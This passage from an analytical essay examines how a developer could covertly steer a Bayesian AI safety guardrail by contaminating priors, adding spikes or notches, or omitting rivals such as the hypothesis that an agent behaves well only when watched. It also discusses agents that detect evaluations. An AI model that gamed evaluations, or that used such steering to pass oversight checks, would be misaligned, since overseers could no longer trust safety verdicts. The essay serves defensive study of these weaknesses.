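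However, an agent that recognises every test would pass all 10,000. Philosophers have long pointed out that a test bears on a hypothesis only in combination with assumptions about the test, and here those assumptions need a prior too. Suppose the prior gives even odds to "same behaviour" and "only when watched". If perfect recognition has 1% of the weight of "only when watched", the 10,000 clean tests lower the estimated probability of harm from 10% to 0.3%, and the guardrail approves the agent. If it has half of that weight, the estimate falls only to about 7%, and the guardrail blocks the agent. A steerer could leave the main prior ratio at an innocent-looking 1 to 1 and get the desired verdict by adjusting this less conspicuous number.

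### Simplicity, related questions and new experiments

The usual suggestion for breaking a tie between hypotheses is to prefer the simpler one. The data can justify some of that preference, because a hypothesis with many adjustable parts spreads its probability over many possible datasets and so gives less to the one observed. But observationally equivalent hypotheses give the observed data the same probability by definition, so this can't break a tie between them.

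When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, a prior that favours short descriptions decides between them by itself. That prior may still be sensible. Simple theories have often done well in science, but we know this from cases where later evidence decided between the theories, and it is hard to check whether the record carries over to cases where no such evidence arrives. It can also be unclear which hypothesis is simpler. "Behaves well" is shorter than "behaves well when watched", but "seeks approval" is about as short as the first and might describe the second agent rather well.

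Links between questions are more useful, because they bring in evidence from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to rely on them heavily, with a single fact about a chemical compound explaining records from many different contexts. Suppose doctors have followed 20 older drugs of the same class for ten years, and 12 of them damaged the liver. If the new drug is a typical member of its class, the chance that it will do so too is about 60%. If it is a case apart, suppose A's figure of 10% applies. The answer then depends on how typical the drug is:

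- With a 90% chance that it is typical, the probability of liver damage is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%.
- With a 10% chance, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

The hospital's threshold of 20% lies between the two. The older drugs help distinguish "late damage" from "no late damage", but the prediction now depends on a prior about similarity instead of the prior about the liver, much as the result in Lim's example depends on the assumed value of $b$.

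This still makes covert steering harder. The general rule about the class also makes predictions for the 20 older drugs, so a distorted rule will conflict with the existing data on them. It is easier to leave the rule alone and treat the new drug as an exception. But a reviewer with access to the system could find that exception and ask about it, and the drug's chemistry might show that there is no good reason for it.

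Hypotheses are observationally equivalent only relative to the available data, so new experiments can distinguish between them. A ten-year follow-up of the patients would do this for the liver question, but the hospital has to decide now.

The difficulty is worse for the payment agent. If it recognises every test, researchers could learn how it behaves without supervision only by using it unsupervised, and the guardrail is supposed to decide whether to allow that use. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Researchers could instead collect data on the network's internal workings, which would distinguish the two kinds of agent if they differ internally in a way that researchers know how to recognise.

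Somebody also has to think the experiment is worth funding. Suppose a funder asks a predictor whether the ten-year follow-up is worthwhile. If the drug is already known to work and the two "works" hypotheses have equal priors, the predictor gives a 50% chance that the study will find liver damage. If somebody has cut the prior of late damage to 1 in 1,000, the predictor gives a 0.1% chance, and the funder will probably spend the money on something else. The steered prior then makes it less likely that anyone will collect the data that could correct it.

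## How small a change to the prior is enough

On most questions the data provide some evidence, so a steerer has to work against it. Even so, changing the prior by only a few per cent can be enough if the steerer chooses carefully where to make the change.

### Contaminated priors

Statisticians who want to know how far a conclusion depends on its prior often study contaminated priors. A contaminated prior keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the original prior $\pi_0$ and gives the remaining share $\varepsilon$ to some other distribution $q$:

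$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q$$

*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) treats $\varepsilon$ as the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in the original prior. According to *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors* (Sivaganesan, 1993), the statistician Peter Huber first studied how far the posterior can move if $q$ can be any distribution, in 1973.

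Let $p$ be the old posterior probability of some claim, and $Z$ the probability that the old system gave to the data. Let $L$ be the highest probability that any single hypothesis gives to the data, among the hypotheses on which the claim is true. The largest posterior probability that contamination can produce is then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,Z\,p + \varepsilon L}{(1-\varepsilon)\,Z + \varepsilon L}.$$

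To reach this maximum, the steerer puts the whole share $\varepsilon$ on the hypothesis that gives the data probability $L$.

Suppose a predictor has learned from a large trial of a drug and gives a 1% probability that the drug causes strokes. One of its hypotheses is that the drug causes strokes only in patients over 70 who take it in the evening. This hypothesis had a tiny prior because it is so contrived, but it happens to match the strokes in the trial very well. It gives the data ten times the probability that the predictor as a whole gave them. Somebody now contaminates the prior by 5%, all of it on this hypothesis. Dividing the formula through by $Z$ gives

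$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 10}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 10} = \frac{0.5095}{1.45} \approx 35\%.$$

A hospital that blocks anything above 20% would have bought the drug before the change and would refuse it afterwards.

Whether 5% is a small change depends on how the priors are compared. The hypothesis can't have had a prior above 0.1%, because ten times that would account for the 1% posterior. So the contamination multiplied its prior by at least fifty. Someone who compares the two priors as a whole will see that 95% of the weight hasn't moved, but someone who thinks to ask about elderly patients in the evening will see an enormous jump.

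The steered prior fits the data better than the old one. Because the denominator is 1.45, the steered prior gives the data 1.45 times their old probability, and the total loss falls by 0.37. (By the bound on lost fit, a 5% contamination can never raise the loss by more than about 0.05.) An auditor who ranked the two priors by fit would pick the steered one. Berger and Berliner study a similar but honest procedure, in which the analyst chooses the best-fitting contaminated prior after looking at the data.

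Lowering a high probability is harder. Suppose the predictor had given strokes a 30% probability, and the best hypothesis without strokes gave the data ten times the average probability. Moving 5% of the prior to that hypothesis lowers the answer to 19.7%, just enough to get past the hospital's guardrail. Moving 5% can't lower it further, because every hypothesis with strokes keeps 95% of its old weight and the steerer can only dilute it.

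A steerer who may also remove weight from hypotheses has more power. Statisticians measure such changes by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Laboratory A's prior for late liver damage was 5%, so a change of 5% in total variation is enough to delete that hypothesis.

### Why more data can make this easier

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a general limit on how far a small change to the prior can move the posterior. If the likelihoods are rescaled so that the highest possible value is 1, and $Z$ is their average under the original prior, then the total variation distance between the posteriors is at most $2/Z$ times the distance between the priors.

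If no hypothesis fits better than the evening hypothesis in the stroke example, $Z$ is 0.1. For a 5% contamination, the limit is then 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. For a 0.5% contamination, the limit is 10 points, and Huber's formula gives an actual rise from 1% to 5.7%.

As data accumulate, the gap between the best hypotheses and the average usually widens, so $Z$ shrinks and the limit loosens. Sprungk's result shows only that sensitivity to the prior can grow in this way, but the lower bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) show that in general it will. If the evening hypothesis gave the data a thousand times their average probability instead of ten times, a contamination of 0.1% would move the answer from 1% to 51%.

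The sceptic's and the enthusiast's estimates of the recovery rate converged as patients came in because both had fixed their priors in advance and had given some weight to rates near the true one. A steerer who chooses the prior after seeing the data can put weight on exactly the hypothesis that best fits the data. He can also take weight away from the truth. Sprungk points out that, when there is a continuum of hypotheses, a tiny change to the prior can remove all the weight from a small neighbourhood of the truth, and the posterior then settles somewhere else however much data arrives.

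Restricting the shape of the prior greatly narrows the range of possible answers. In one of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test with a standard error of 10, and the goal is to find the probability that the child's true score is above 100. The original prior is a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 15. With arbitrary 10% contamination, Huber's formula gives a range of about 82% to 92% for this probability. When Sivaganesan allows the same 10% contamination but requires the prior to keep its single peak and its median at 100, the range is 89% to 91%.

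A single peak makes sense for test scores because they lie on a scale. The equivalent is less clear for a predictor whose hypotheses are causal models of the world. The closest equivalent may be a rule that makes each hypothesis's prior depend on its length.

### The brittleness theorems

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved a more extreme result for the case where the hypotheses can change slightly as well as the prior. In one of their definitions, two models are close if each hypothesis in the first is within a small total variation distance $\alpha$ of its counterpart in the second.

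For any $\alpha$ above zero, however small, if the instruments are precise enough, the models within a distance $\alpha$ of the original produce posterior answers that span the entire range possible under the original prior. This holds for any dataset, regardless of size. The main condition is that no hypothesis assigns positive probability to a single exact value, which most standard models of continuous quantities satisfy.

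A simple version of the construction needs only one reading of a liver enzyme, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 to four decimal places. If the drug is harmless, every level is equally likely. If it is harmful, the probability of each level is proportional to the level. The prior for "harmful" is 1%. A reading of 0.2000 is 0.4 times as probable under "harmful" as under "harmless", so the posterior for "harmful" is 0.4%.

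Suppose we replace "harmless" with a near copy that rules out a reading of exactly 0.2000 and spreads the missing probability over the other readings. This changes no event's probability by more than 0.0001. But the laboratory's reading was 0.2000, so "harmless" is now impossible and the posterior for "harmful" is 100%. A thousand further readings that look harmless could not change this, because its likelihood is a product and one of the factors is zero.

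Owhadi and colleagues use a softer notch in their own example, cutting the probability near the observed value to a billionth for all but the most extreme hypotheses. This moves the estimate of an unknown average from 0.5 to nearly 1.

Notches usually make the fit much worse. In the enzyme example, they make the reading about 250 times less probable. *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (Wallstrom and Higdon, 2013) works through a case with four low readings, where the notches leave only hypotheses that predict high ones. One of the remaining hypotheses gives readings that low a probability of about $10^{-38}$. Steering this way would fail the condition that covert steering loses little fit.

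However, instead of cutting a notch, a steerer can add a spike at the reading already observed. If "harmful" puts 1% of its probability on that reading, 0.2000, and "harmless" is unchanged, the posterior for "harmful" rises from 0.4% to about 50%, and the probability of the data doubles.

A second theorem applies when an analyst specifies only part of the prior. Suppose she states her beliefs about the first $k$ moments of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 (the averages of the variable, its square, its cube and so on). However large $k$ is, if the readings are precise enough, some prior consistent with those beliefs will put the estimated average near 0, and another will put it near 1.

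In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, Owhadi and Scovel (2018) derived a formula for the precision that guarantees brittleness when an analyst spreads her beliefs evenly over the possible moments. If she fixes only the average, a single reading accurate to one part in a million guarantees that some prior pushes the estimate above 0.9. With ten moments fixed, the formula guarantees this only for a reading accurate to about 44 decimal places, which no instrument can provide. Less precise readings may still allow smaller shifts, but Owhadi and colleagues say that at a fixed precision the effect seems to disappear once the analyst fixes enough moments.

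### Are the worst models too silly to matter?

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but deny that it has much bearing on Bayesian practice. The worst models have notches exactly where the data fell. Nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe such a model afterwards.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that robust Bayesian analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so the same complaint would rule out the whole field. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) say it would be circular to reject only the priors that depend *too much* on the data, because the degree of dependence is also what makes the answer brittle.

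Other critics think total variation is too weak a measure of closeness. The usual alternative is relative entropy, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. It is infinite if the second model rules out something the first allows, so it excludes the notch in the enzyme example. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, answer that no realistic amount of data can distinguish two models that differ by less than a billionth in total variation. They also think closeness in relative entropy is a strong assumption to make when certifying a safety-critical system. Relative entropy doesn't exclude the softer notch either. Cutting the probability of the reading 0.2000 to a billionth of its old value gives a relative entropy of only about 0.002, and still makes "harmful" almost certain.

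A more direct remedy is to limit how much the hypotheses may differ in the probability they give to the actual data. Owhadi and colleagues tested this on an estimate of the probability that a reading exceeds 3/4, when the analyst knows only that she expects readings to average 3/8. Before she sees any data, that probability can be at most 50%. They then required every hypothesis to give the dataset a probability within a factor $\alpha$ of some reference value.

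| Permitted factor | Highest possible answer after the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% |

With a factor of 1, nobody can manipulate the answer, but nobody can learn from the data either, because all hypotheses predict it equally well. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness. This seems to be the part of their work that the objections don't undermine, since it doesn't depend on strange-looking notches.

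Bayesian inference is more robust when there are only a few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, there is a 91% chance that it is the one that always does. Getting the number of coins or their fairness slightly wrong hardly changes this figure, because ten heads in a row is not so rare that a small adjustment could rule it out. Text probably gets less protection from having finitely many symbols than it seems to, because a language model gives any particular page such a small probability that it could rule the page out while changing almost nothing else.

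In an online exchange, the statistician Christian Hennig suggested that Bayesians could avoid the dangerous priors "because they look silly". Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in an update also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, agreed that the most extreme ones look silly. They also agreed that a prior is robust if the possible parameter values are bounded, one of them is true, and the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of those values. But they maintain that even a smooth, ordinary prior can be fragile if none of the hypotheses is exactly true.

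Sprungk later explained that his stability result and the brittleness theorems can both be right because they measure changes to a model differently. Owhadi and colleagues compare two models' predictions over all the data that might have been observed, and a notch hardly changes those. Sprungk compares the log-likelihoods of the data that were actually observed, which the notch changes by a huge amount.

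The critics seem to have the stronger argument where honest analysts are concerned, because a statistician who writes down a sensible model has little reason to worry that she has put a notch in it by accident. But their argument doesn't cover someone who adds a notch deliberately to steer the predictions.

### A designer who has seen the data

Wallstrom and Higdon's objection assumes that the analyst fixes the model before the data arrive. The developer of an AI predictor usually works in the other order. The training data already exist, engineers can search them, and they can train many versions of a system on the same records before they settle on one. They know where the data points are. (They could also delete or copy records, which can move a posterior without any change to the prior.)

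The other half of the objection, that nobody would believe such a model, assumes that somebody examines it. A statistician's model might fill half a page, and readers would notice a notch. A predictor's prior may be implicit in its architecture and training procedure, and spread over more hypotheses than anyone could list, so colleagues who would reject the evening hypothesis in a journal article may never see it.

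A steerer with this access wouldn't need notches, because contamination is simpler. It uses an ordinary hypothesis that already fits well, which the steerer can find by looking at the data.

A strict preference for short hypotheses would block much of this steering. Specifying a spike's location as 0.2000, to four decimals, takes about 13 bits, which divides the hypothesis's prior by about 10,000. The spike can raise the probability of the reading by at most the same factor, from 0.0001 to 1, so memorising the data gives no advantage. A notched copy of "harmless" incurs the same penalty, and the plain version remains in the hypothesis space at full weight. The evening hypothesis would have a prior of 5% only if its two extra conditions fit into about four bits. The steerer therefore has to break the rule or choose a language in which those conditions are short.

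New data also make the steering less effective. If the evening hypothesis matched the first trial by luck, it will probably predict the next trial's results poorly. Suppose it gives the new results a tenth of the probability that the other hypotheses give them, and that the new results don't otherwise bear on strokes. The answer then drops from 35% to about 6%. But this only helps if the steerer hadn't seen the second trial when he fixed the prior, and if somebody runs that trial before the hospital has to decide.

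### Climate sensitivity

Researchers can end up this far apart without anybody trying to steer. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It equals the extra heating from the doubling, about 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by a feedback parameter, which is the additional heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. A researcher with no strong opinion might spread her prior evenly over the feedback parameter or evenly over the sensitivity. She can't do both, because the two are inversely proportional.

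Suppose satellite measurements put the feedback parameter at 2.0, with a standard error of 0.6. The probability of more than 6 degrees of warming then depends heavily on the scale she chose:

| Prior | Probability of more than 6 degrees |
|---|---|
| Even over the feedback parameter | 1% |
| Even over sensitivities from 0 to 10 degrees | 8% |
| Even over sensitivities from 0 to 20 degrees | 14% |

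Frame and colleagues showed in 2005 that estimates of climate sensitivity depend critically on the prior, and argued that the purpose of the forecast should guide the choice of prior. Annan and Hargreaves objected in 2011 that a uniform prior over sensitivity doesn't express ignorance. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 degrees gives a 70% chance that sensitivity is above 6 degrees before any data are considered, and hardly any climate scientist believes the chance is that high.

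Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, similarly complained that the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) changed what a study based on observations appeared to have found by changing its prior. Forster and Gregory had estimated the feedback parameter from satellite data, in a way that roughly amounts to an even prior over that parameter. The IPCC restated their result with an even prior over sensitivity, which made very high sensitivity values look more likely. Lewis argued that this prior was not neutral. In the IPCC's defence, putting studies on a common prior makes them easier to compare, and an even prior over sensitivity avoids dismissing dangerous values in advance.

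Both scales have respectable defenders, so a developer who wanted a high or a low number could pick the scale that produces it and cite the literature. More precise measurements would prevent this. If the standard error in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the probability of more than 6 degrees would be below 0.01% under all three priors.

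## Leaving rival hypotheses out

The climate researchers all gave high climate sensitivities some weight, though they disagreed about how much, so better measurements could have settled the argument. Someone steering a prediction can prevent evidence from settling an argument by leaving out the inconvenient hypothesis.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to give a probability of exactly zero only to logical falsehoods and exactly one only to logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken." Lindley wanted people to keep a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise they wouldn't change their minds even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

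The proof takes one line. If a hypothesis $h$ has a prior of zero, then for any data $D$ that the system thought possible,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h) \times 0}{P(D)} = 0.$$

A prior of one is as permanent as a prior of zero, because it leaves zero for every rival. When a hypothesis is missing, evidence that should have supported it supports the others instead. If patients' livers fail and a predictor has no hypothesis of late damage, it will favour whichever listed hypothesis makes the failures most likely, such as a bad batch.

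Unlike a hypothesis that has been left out, one with a tiny prior can become probable with enough evidence. If each sample of cheese is 1,000 times more probable on a cheese moon, three independent samples turn odds of one in a million into 1,000 to 1 in favour. Bengio and colleagues proved a more general guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). If the data come from one of the theories, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. A true theory that starts at 0.2 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.01.

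A hypothesis can also be left out without anyone assigning it a prior probability of zero. The system's language may be unable to express it. A program that describes only recovery rates can't represent "damages the liver ten years later", and changing its prior won't help until someone extends the language. Or the language may be able to express the hypothesis, but the system's search never finds it. The hypothesis then contributes nothing to the average, though someone can restore it by directing the search to it.

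### A rival that fits equally well

Take three hypotheses about an AI agent that fit its records equally well, so that the posterior equals the prior.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasionally careless | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Behaves only when watched | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.104 |

With all three hypotheses, the predictor's answer is 0.104. If "behaves only when watched" is left out, the other two have a weight of 0.5 each, and the answer falls to 0.005. Both sets fit the data equally well, but a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the agent in the first case and approve it in the second.

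A developer could get the same approval by keeping the third hypothesis and cutting its prior to 1%, which brings the answer to 0.00995. But the two methods respond differently to new evidence. If a leaked log of the agent's behaviour on an unsupervised night is 1,000 times more probable under "behaves only when watched" than under the other hypotheses, the 1% prior becomes a 91% posterior, and the estimated probability of harm rises to 46%. A predictor without the hypothesis can never go above 1%, because its answer is an average of the remaining hypotheses' estimates, the highest of which is 1%.

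Omitting a hypothesis leaves the steerer with no suspicious number to explain. A reviewer may question a 1% prior on a list, but has to think of a missing hypothesis unaided. The disadvantage is that the remaining hypotheses will fit the data very poorly if logs like this keep arriving.

Honest people often discover that they have missed a hypothesis because the ones they considered fit the data badly. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five test positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion with precautions and about one in 3,000 without. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she was undecided about the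 kitchen before the tests and gives contamination a prior of 1%, its posterior is 98%, and she is back to roughly even odds about the kitchen.

The inspector had reason to suspect that a hypothesis was missing, because neither of hers could explain the results. The agent's records provide no such reason, since "reliable" and "occasionally careless" explain them as well as the missing hypothesis does.

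### Room for "something else"

An obvious precaution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The statisticians Leonard Savage, George Barnard and Lindley argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Savage said that one can always complete a list by adding "something else" at the bottom. He admitted that the probability of the data under "something else" would be vague, but thought the method workable for someone who could believe in good faith that "something else" was improbable. (A steerer who has removed a hypothesis that he takes seriously doesn't meet this condition.)

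Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Nobody knows, and without that probability Bayes' rule can't be applied. Formally, the likelihood of the catch-all is an average over everything that isn't on the list:

$$P(D \mid \text{something else}) = \sum_{\text{unlisted } h} P(D \mid h)\,P(h \mid \text{something else})$$

The weights in this average are probabilities of hypotheses that nobody has formulated, so they could be almost anything, and so could the likelihoods. In a comment on the post, Michael Lew mentions the hypothesis that a particular sequence of ten coin tosses was bound to happen. The sequence has a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. Lew would give the hypothesis a prior of zero, which is understandable but breaks Cromwell's rule.

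In the agent example, a catch-all with a prior of 0.2 could replace "behaves only when watched". The answer then depends on how well the catch-all fits the records, compared with the listed hypotheses, and on how much harm it predicts:

| Relative fit of the catch-all | Probability of harm under it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.359 |

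A developer can therefore obey Cromwell's rule, add a generous catch-all, and still choose the verdict.

Lindley's simpler answer was that a posterior describes only the hypotheses suggested so far, and new ones can be added when somebody thinks of them. His prior for everything else might be $\varepsilon$, and the posterior was conditional on the other $1-\varepsilon$. Barnard replied that $\varepsilon$ could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance." He also objected that conditional probabilities from different lists of hypotheses aren't comparable. If two pennies each have a one-third probability of being fair, but the statistician considered different alternatives for each, there is no reason to treat the pennies alike.

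Lindley's position is consistent, and it may be the best that a statistician can do, but a probability can mislead someone who doesn't know what it is conditional on. Egon Pearson, another statistician at the discussion, suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they get to the answer. A hospital that buys a predictor doesn't know the condition even at the start, because it never saw the list of hypotheses.

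Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point assumes that there is one, but californium might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. A posterior over melting points leaves out these possibilities and can still look very precise. Similarly, a question about how often an agent makes mistakes may leave out the possibility that it makes them on purpose.

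Physicists have found a way to make a catch-all more definite. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) models how much to believe in two proposed extensions of particle physics, supersymmetry and grand unification. For each piece of evidence that these theories could explain, the model adds the hypothesis that some other new theory explains it. This avoids part of Barnard's problem, because the added hypothesis is defined by how it relates to the evidence. The prior of the added hypothesis still matters a great deal. For example, suppose a theory has a prior of 10%, and the evidence is certain if either the theory or an independent rival is right and impossible otherwise. The theory's posterior is 53% if the rival's prior is 10%, but only 18% if the rival's prior is 50%.

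### How much to keep in reserve

Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle the catch-all's prior. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that it shouldn't have a number. This acknowledges our ignorance, but without a number we can't calculate the overall probability of harm, only the probability of harm if the list of hypotheses is complete. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% probability of harm would have to treat this conditional probability as the overall one.

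In 1992, John Earman considered giving the catch-all hypothesis a numerical prior. Each new theory gets its prior from the catch-all's share, and the old theories keep theirs. Wenmackers and Romeijn explain that Earman wasn't satisfied with this, because later theories get smaller and smaller priors and because it describes scientific revolutions poorly. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory gets half of what is left, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth gets about 0.0002. A developer could exploit this by adding harmless hypotheses first, so that little probability is left when somebody proposes one that predicts harm.

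Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that we should expect good hypotheses to be missing. In the history of science, he found repeated cases of what he calls unconceived alternatives, theories that scientists failed to think of even though their evidence supported them just as well, and that later scientists accepted. Critics often reply that science now has many more people and much better instruments, so the old failures are weaker evidence about current theories. That seems fair for a subject that thousands of people have studied for decades, but less so for a new kind of AI agent. Stanford's history also gives a steerer a good excuse, because if honest scientists regularly overlook important hypotheses, an overlooked hypothesis is weak evidence of dishonesty.

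Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the catch-all as the set of all probability functions over the evidence that no known theory produces. They use sets of probabilities for it instead of a single number, which they think avoids Earman's objections. When somebody thinks of a new theory, the catch-all splits into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. In the agent example, a predictor that had only "reliable" and "occasionally careless" at 0.5 each could add "behaves only when watched" at 0.2 and scale the others down to 0.4 each. The rule fixes the ratio between the two old hypotheses but not the 0.2, which determines the verdict.

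The new theory also gets credit for evidence collected before it was proposed, as the inspector's contaminated-strips explanation did. An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will eventually predict as well as the true hypothesis does. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses that guarantee because it gives new theories this credit. Someone can keep inventing false hypotheses that match the past perfectly, which can stop the system from ever settling on the true one.

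Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a form of the guarantee by setting a new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability the system itself gave those data, so the hypothesis gains nothing from old evidence. This would stop a steerer who tailors a hypothesis to a finished trial. It would also slow the inspector, whose contaminated-strips hypothesis would stay at 1% after the first five dishes and reach only about 5% after a sixth positive. The rule makes no difference when the late hypothesis fits the past data only as well as the old ones, as in the agent example, because it would have gained nothing from those data anyway.

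An outsider might also watch how a developer's probabilities change when they add a new hypothesis. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), Piermont asks what an observer could check about a person who becomes aware of new possibilities. Under the extended form of Bayesianism he studies, the relative probability of two old events may change only if the evidence contradicts part of one of them. A developer who adds a harmful hypothesis and quietly changes the relative probabilities of the old ones to cancel its effect would break this rule. But Piermont also shows that, outside trivial cases, the rule imposes no constraint when the discovery is a new dimension of the problem that no combination of the old statements could describe. The rule therefore doesn't limit the developer when the discovery is most important.

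### A language that can express everything

The safety argument for Scientist AI requires the AI's class of models to contain at least one correct model, a condition statisticians call realizability. Bengio and colleagues define a correct model as one that gives the world's true probabilities once the prior is conditioned on it. They think the condition is plausible because the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, computer programs can carry out every step-by-step calculation, so this combination should be able to express every known scientific model.

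*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) goes further and proposes a universal class that already contains any reasonable hypothesis, so that the problem of new hypotheses is "formally solved". A hypothesis $H$ that somebody proposes later gets the prior it would have had at the start, $2^{-K(H)}$, where $K(H)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. As with the spike at the enzyme reading, a hypothesis tailored to the data needs a longer program, which lowers its prior.

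Mathematically, this addresses the worry about hypotheses that arrive late better than any catch-all does. But no algorithm can calculate $K(H)$ for every hypothesis, and its value for a given hypothesis depends on the programming language. A universal class also guarantees only that a hypothesis can be expressed. English can express "this agent behaves only when watched", but a system that never considers that hypothesis will give the same answers as one that can't express it.

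The data can't always show whether a laboratory has met the realizability condition either. A laboratory that deleted "behaves only when watched" still has a correct model on its list if the agent is reliable, but not if the agent is only pretending. As long as the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the data can't distinguish these cases.

A positive prior isn't much protection if it is tiny. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* bounds the probability of harm under the true theory $i^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

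$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \le \max_i \frac{P(i \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The numerator is the largest product, across all theories, of a theory's weight and the harm it predicts. If that product is 0.0001, $\delta$ is 5% and the true theory has a prior of 0.2, the true probability of harm is at most 1%. If somebody cuts the true theory's prior to one in a million, the limit becomes 2,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the prior is zero, the formula is undefined.

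### Hypotheses that the search misses

Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that training can miss good theories. They compare the possible theories to a landscape in which height represents probability, and training to a blind person exploring it with only an altimeter. The explorer can guess where mountains are from the ones already found, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot, and there are far too many spots. Training may therefore miss a whole mountain, meaning a group of related theories that all explain the data well.

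They distinguish leaving out a rival hypothesis from getting the details of a theory slightly wrong. For the second problem, they suggest estimating the error and making the guardrail more cautious. It is hard to see how that would help with the first, because estimating the error in one theory gives little information about whether a rival has been left out.

Limited computing power can also lower a hypothesis's weight after the system has found it. Bengio and colleagues expect approximate inference to underestimate how well a theory fits if its predictions require a lot of computation. A hypothesis that requires simulating ten years of liver chemistry could therefore get less weight than "no late damage", even though an exact calculation would weight them equally.

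All this makes it easy for a dishonest developer to disguise a deliberate omission. In the 2026 design, the Explainer suggests which unobserved facts might be relevant to a question, and the Predictor learns about them partly from these suggestions. An engineer could train the Explainer mostly on short-term drug effects, or allow it only a few suggestions per question to save money. The Predictor might then learn very little about late damage. If an outsider noticed the gap, the laboratory could point to the 2025 paper's warning that there would be gaps.

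The excuse that the search missed a hypothesis is much weaker once somebody names the hypothesis. The laboratory can score any hypothesis, even one the search didn't find, so it can write down "the drug works and causes late liver damage" and estimate its prior times its likelihood. If the result is close to that of its rivals, the search did miss it, and the laboratory has no good reason to leave it out of the next version. If the result is far lower even though the hypothesis fits the data equally well, the prior is responsible, and the laboratory has to defend the prior. Training the system again from different random starting points would also help a little, because an accidental omission should sometimes disappear. A deliberate omission should keep coming back, but so should one caused by an honest weakness in the search method.

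A deliberate omission can look like a failure to think of the hypothesis until someone outside thinks of it. Any toxicologist would think of liver damage, but it is less clear who would think of a new way for an AI agent to fail.

Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system access to all existing human scientific theories, so that it can at least evaluate them. They say this wouldn't guarantee that the system finds better theories, but would ensure that it doesn't neglect any that scientists have already proposed. The rule is useful against steering because a laboratory couldn't blame a failed search for leaving out a theory that is in the literature. If the laboratory published its list of hypotheses, outsiders could also look for gaps.

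But many of the hypotheses that matter for a decision aren't in the literature. Scientists have published general theories about how drugs injure the liver, but the claim that a particular drug does so may appear only in the manufacturer's unpublished animal studies. Somebody would have to combine the general theory with the facts about the drug, and could miss the hypothesis at that step too. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a theory, including whether to count a nurse's blog post that raises concerns about the drug.

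The proposal also does not specify how much weight a theory should get. A developer could list the theory that the agent behaves well only when watched, cite the papers that suggested it, and still give it a prior low enough for the agent to pass the guardrail.

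## Searching for a specification, and extreme bounds analysis

Economists leave hypotheses out whenever they choose the variables for a regression, an equation that estimates how an outcome changes with each of several variables. Omitting a variable is equivalent to being certain that its effect is zero, and no data can then change that conclusion. Readers rarely learn which variables the economist considered, so she can omit variables to get the answer she wants.

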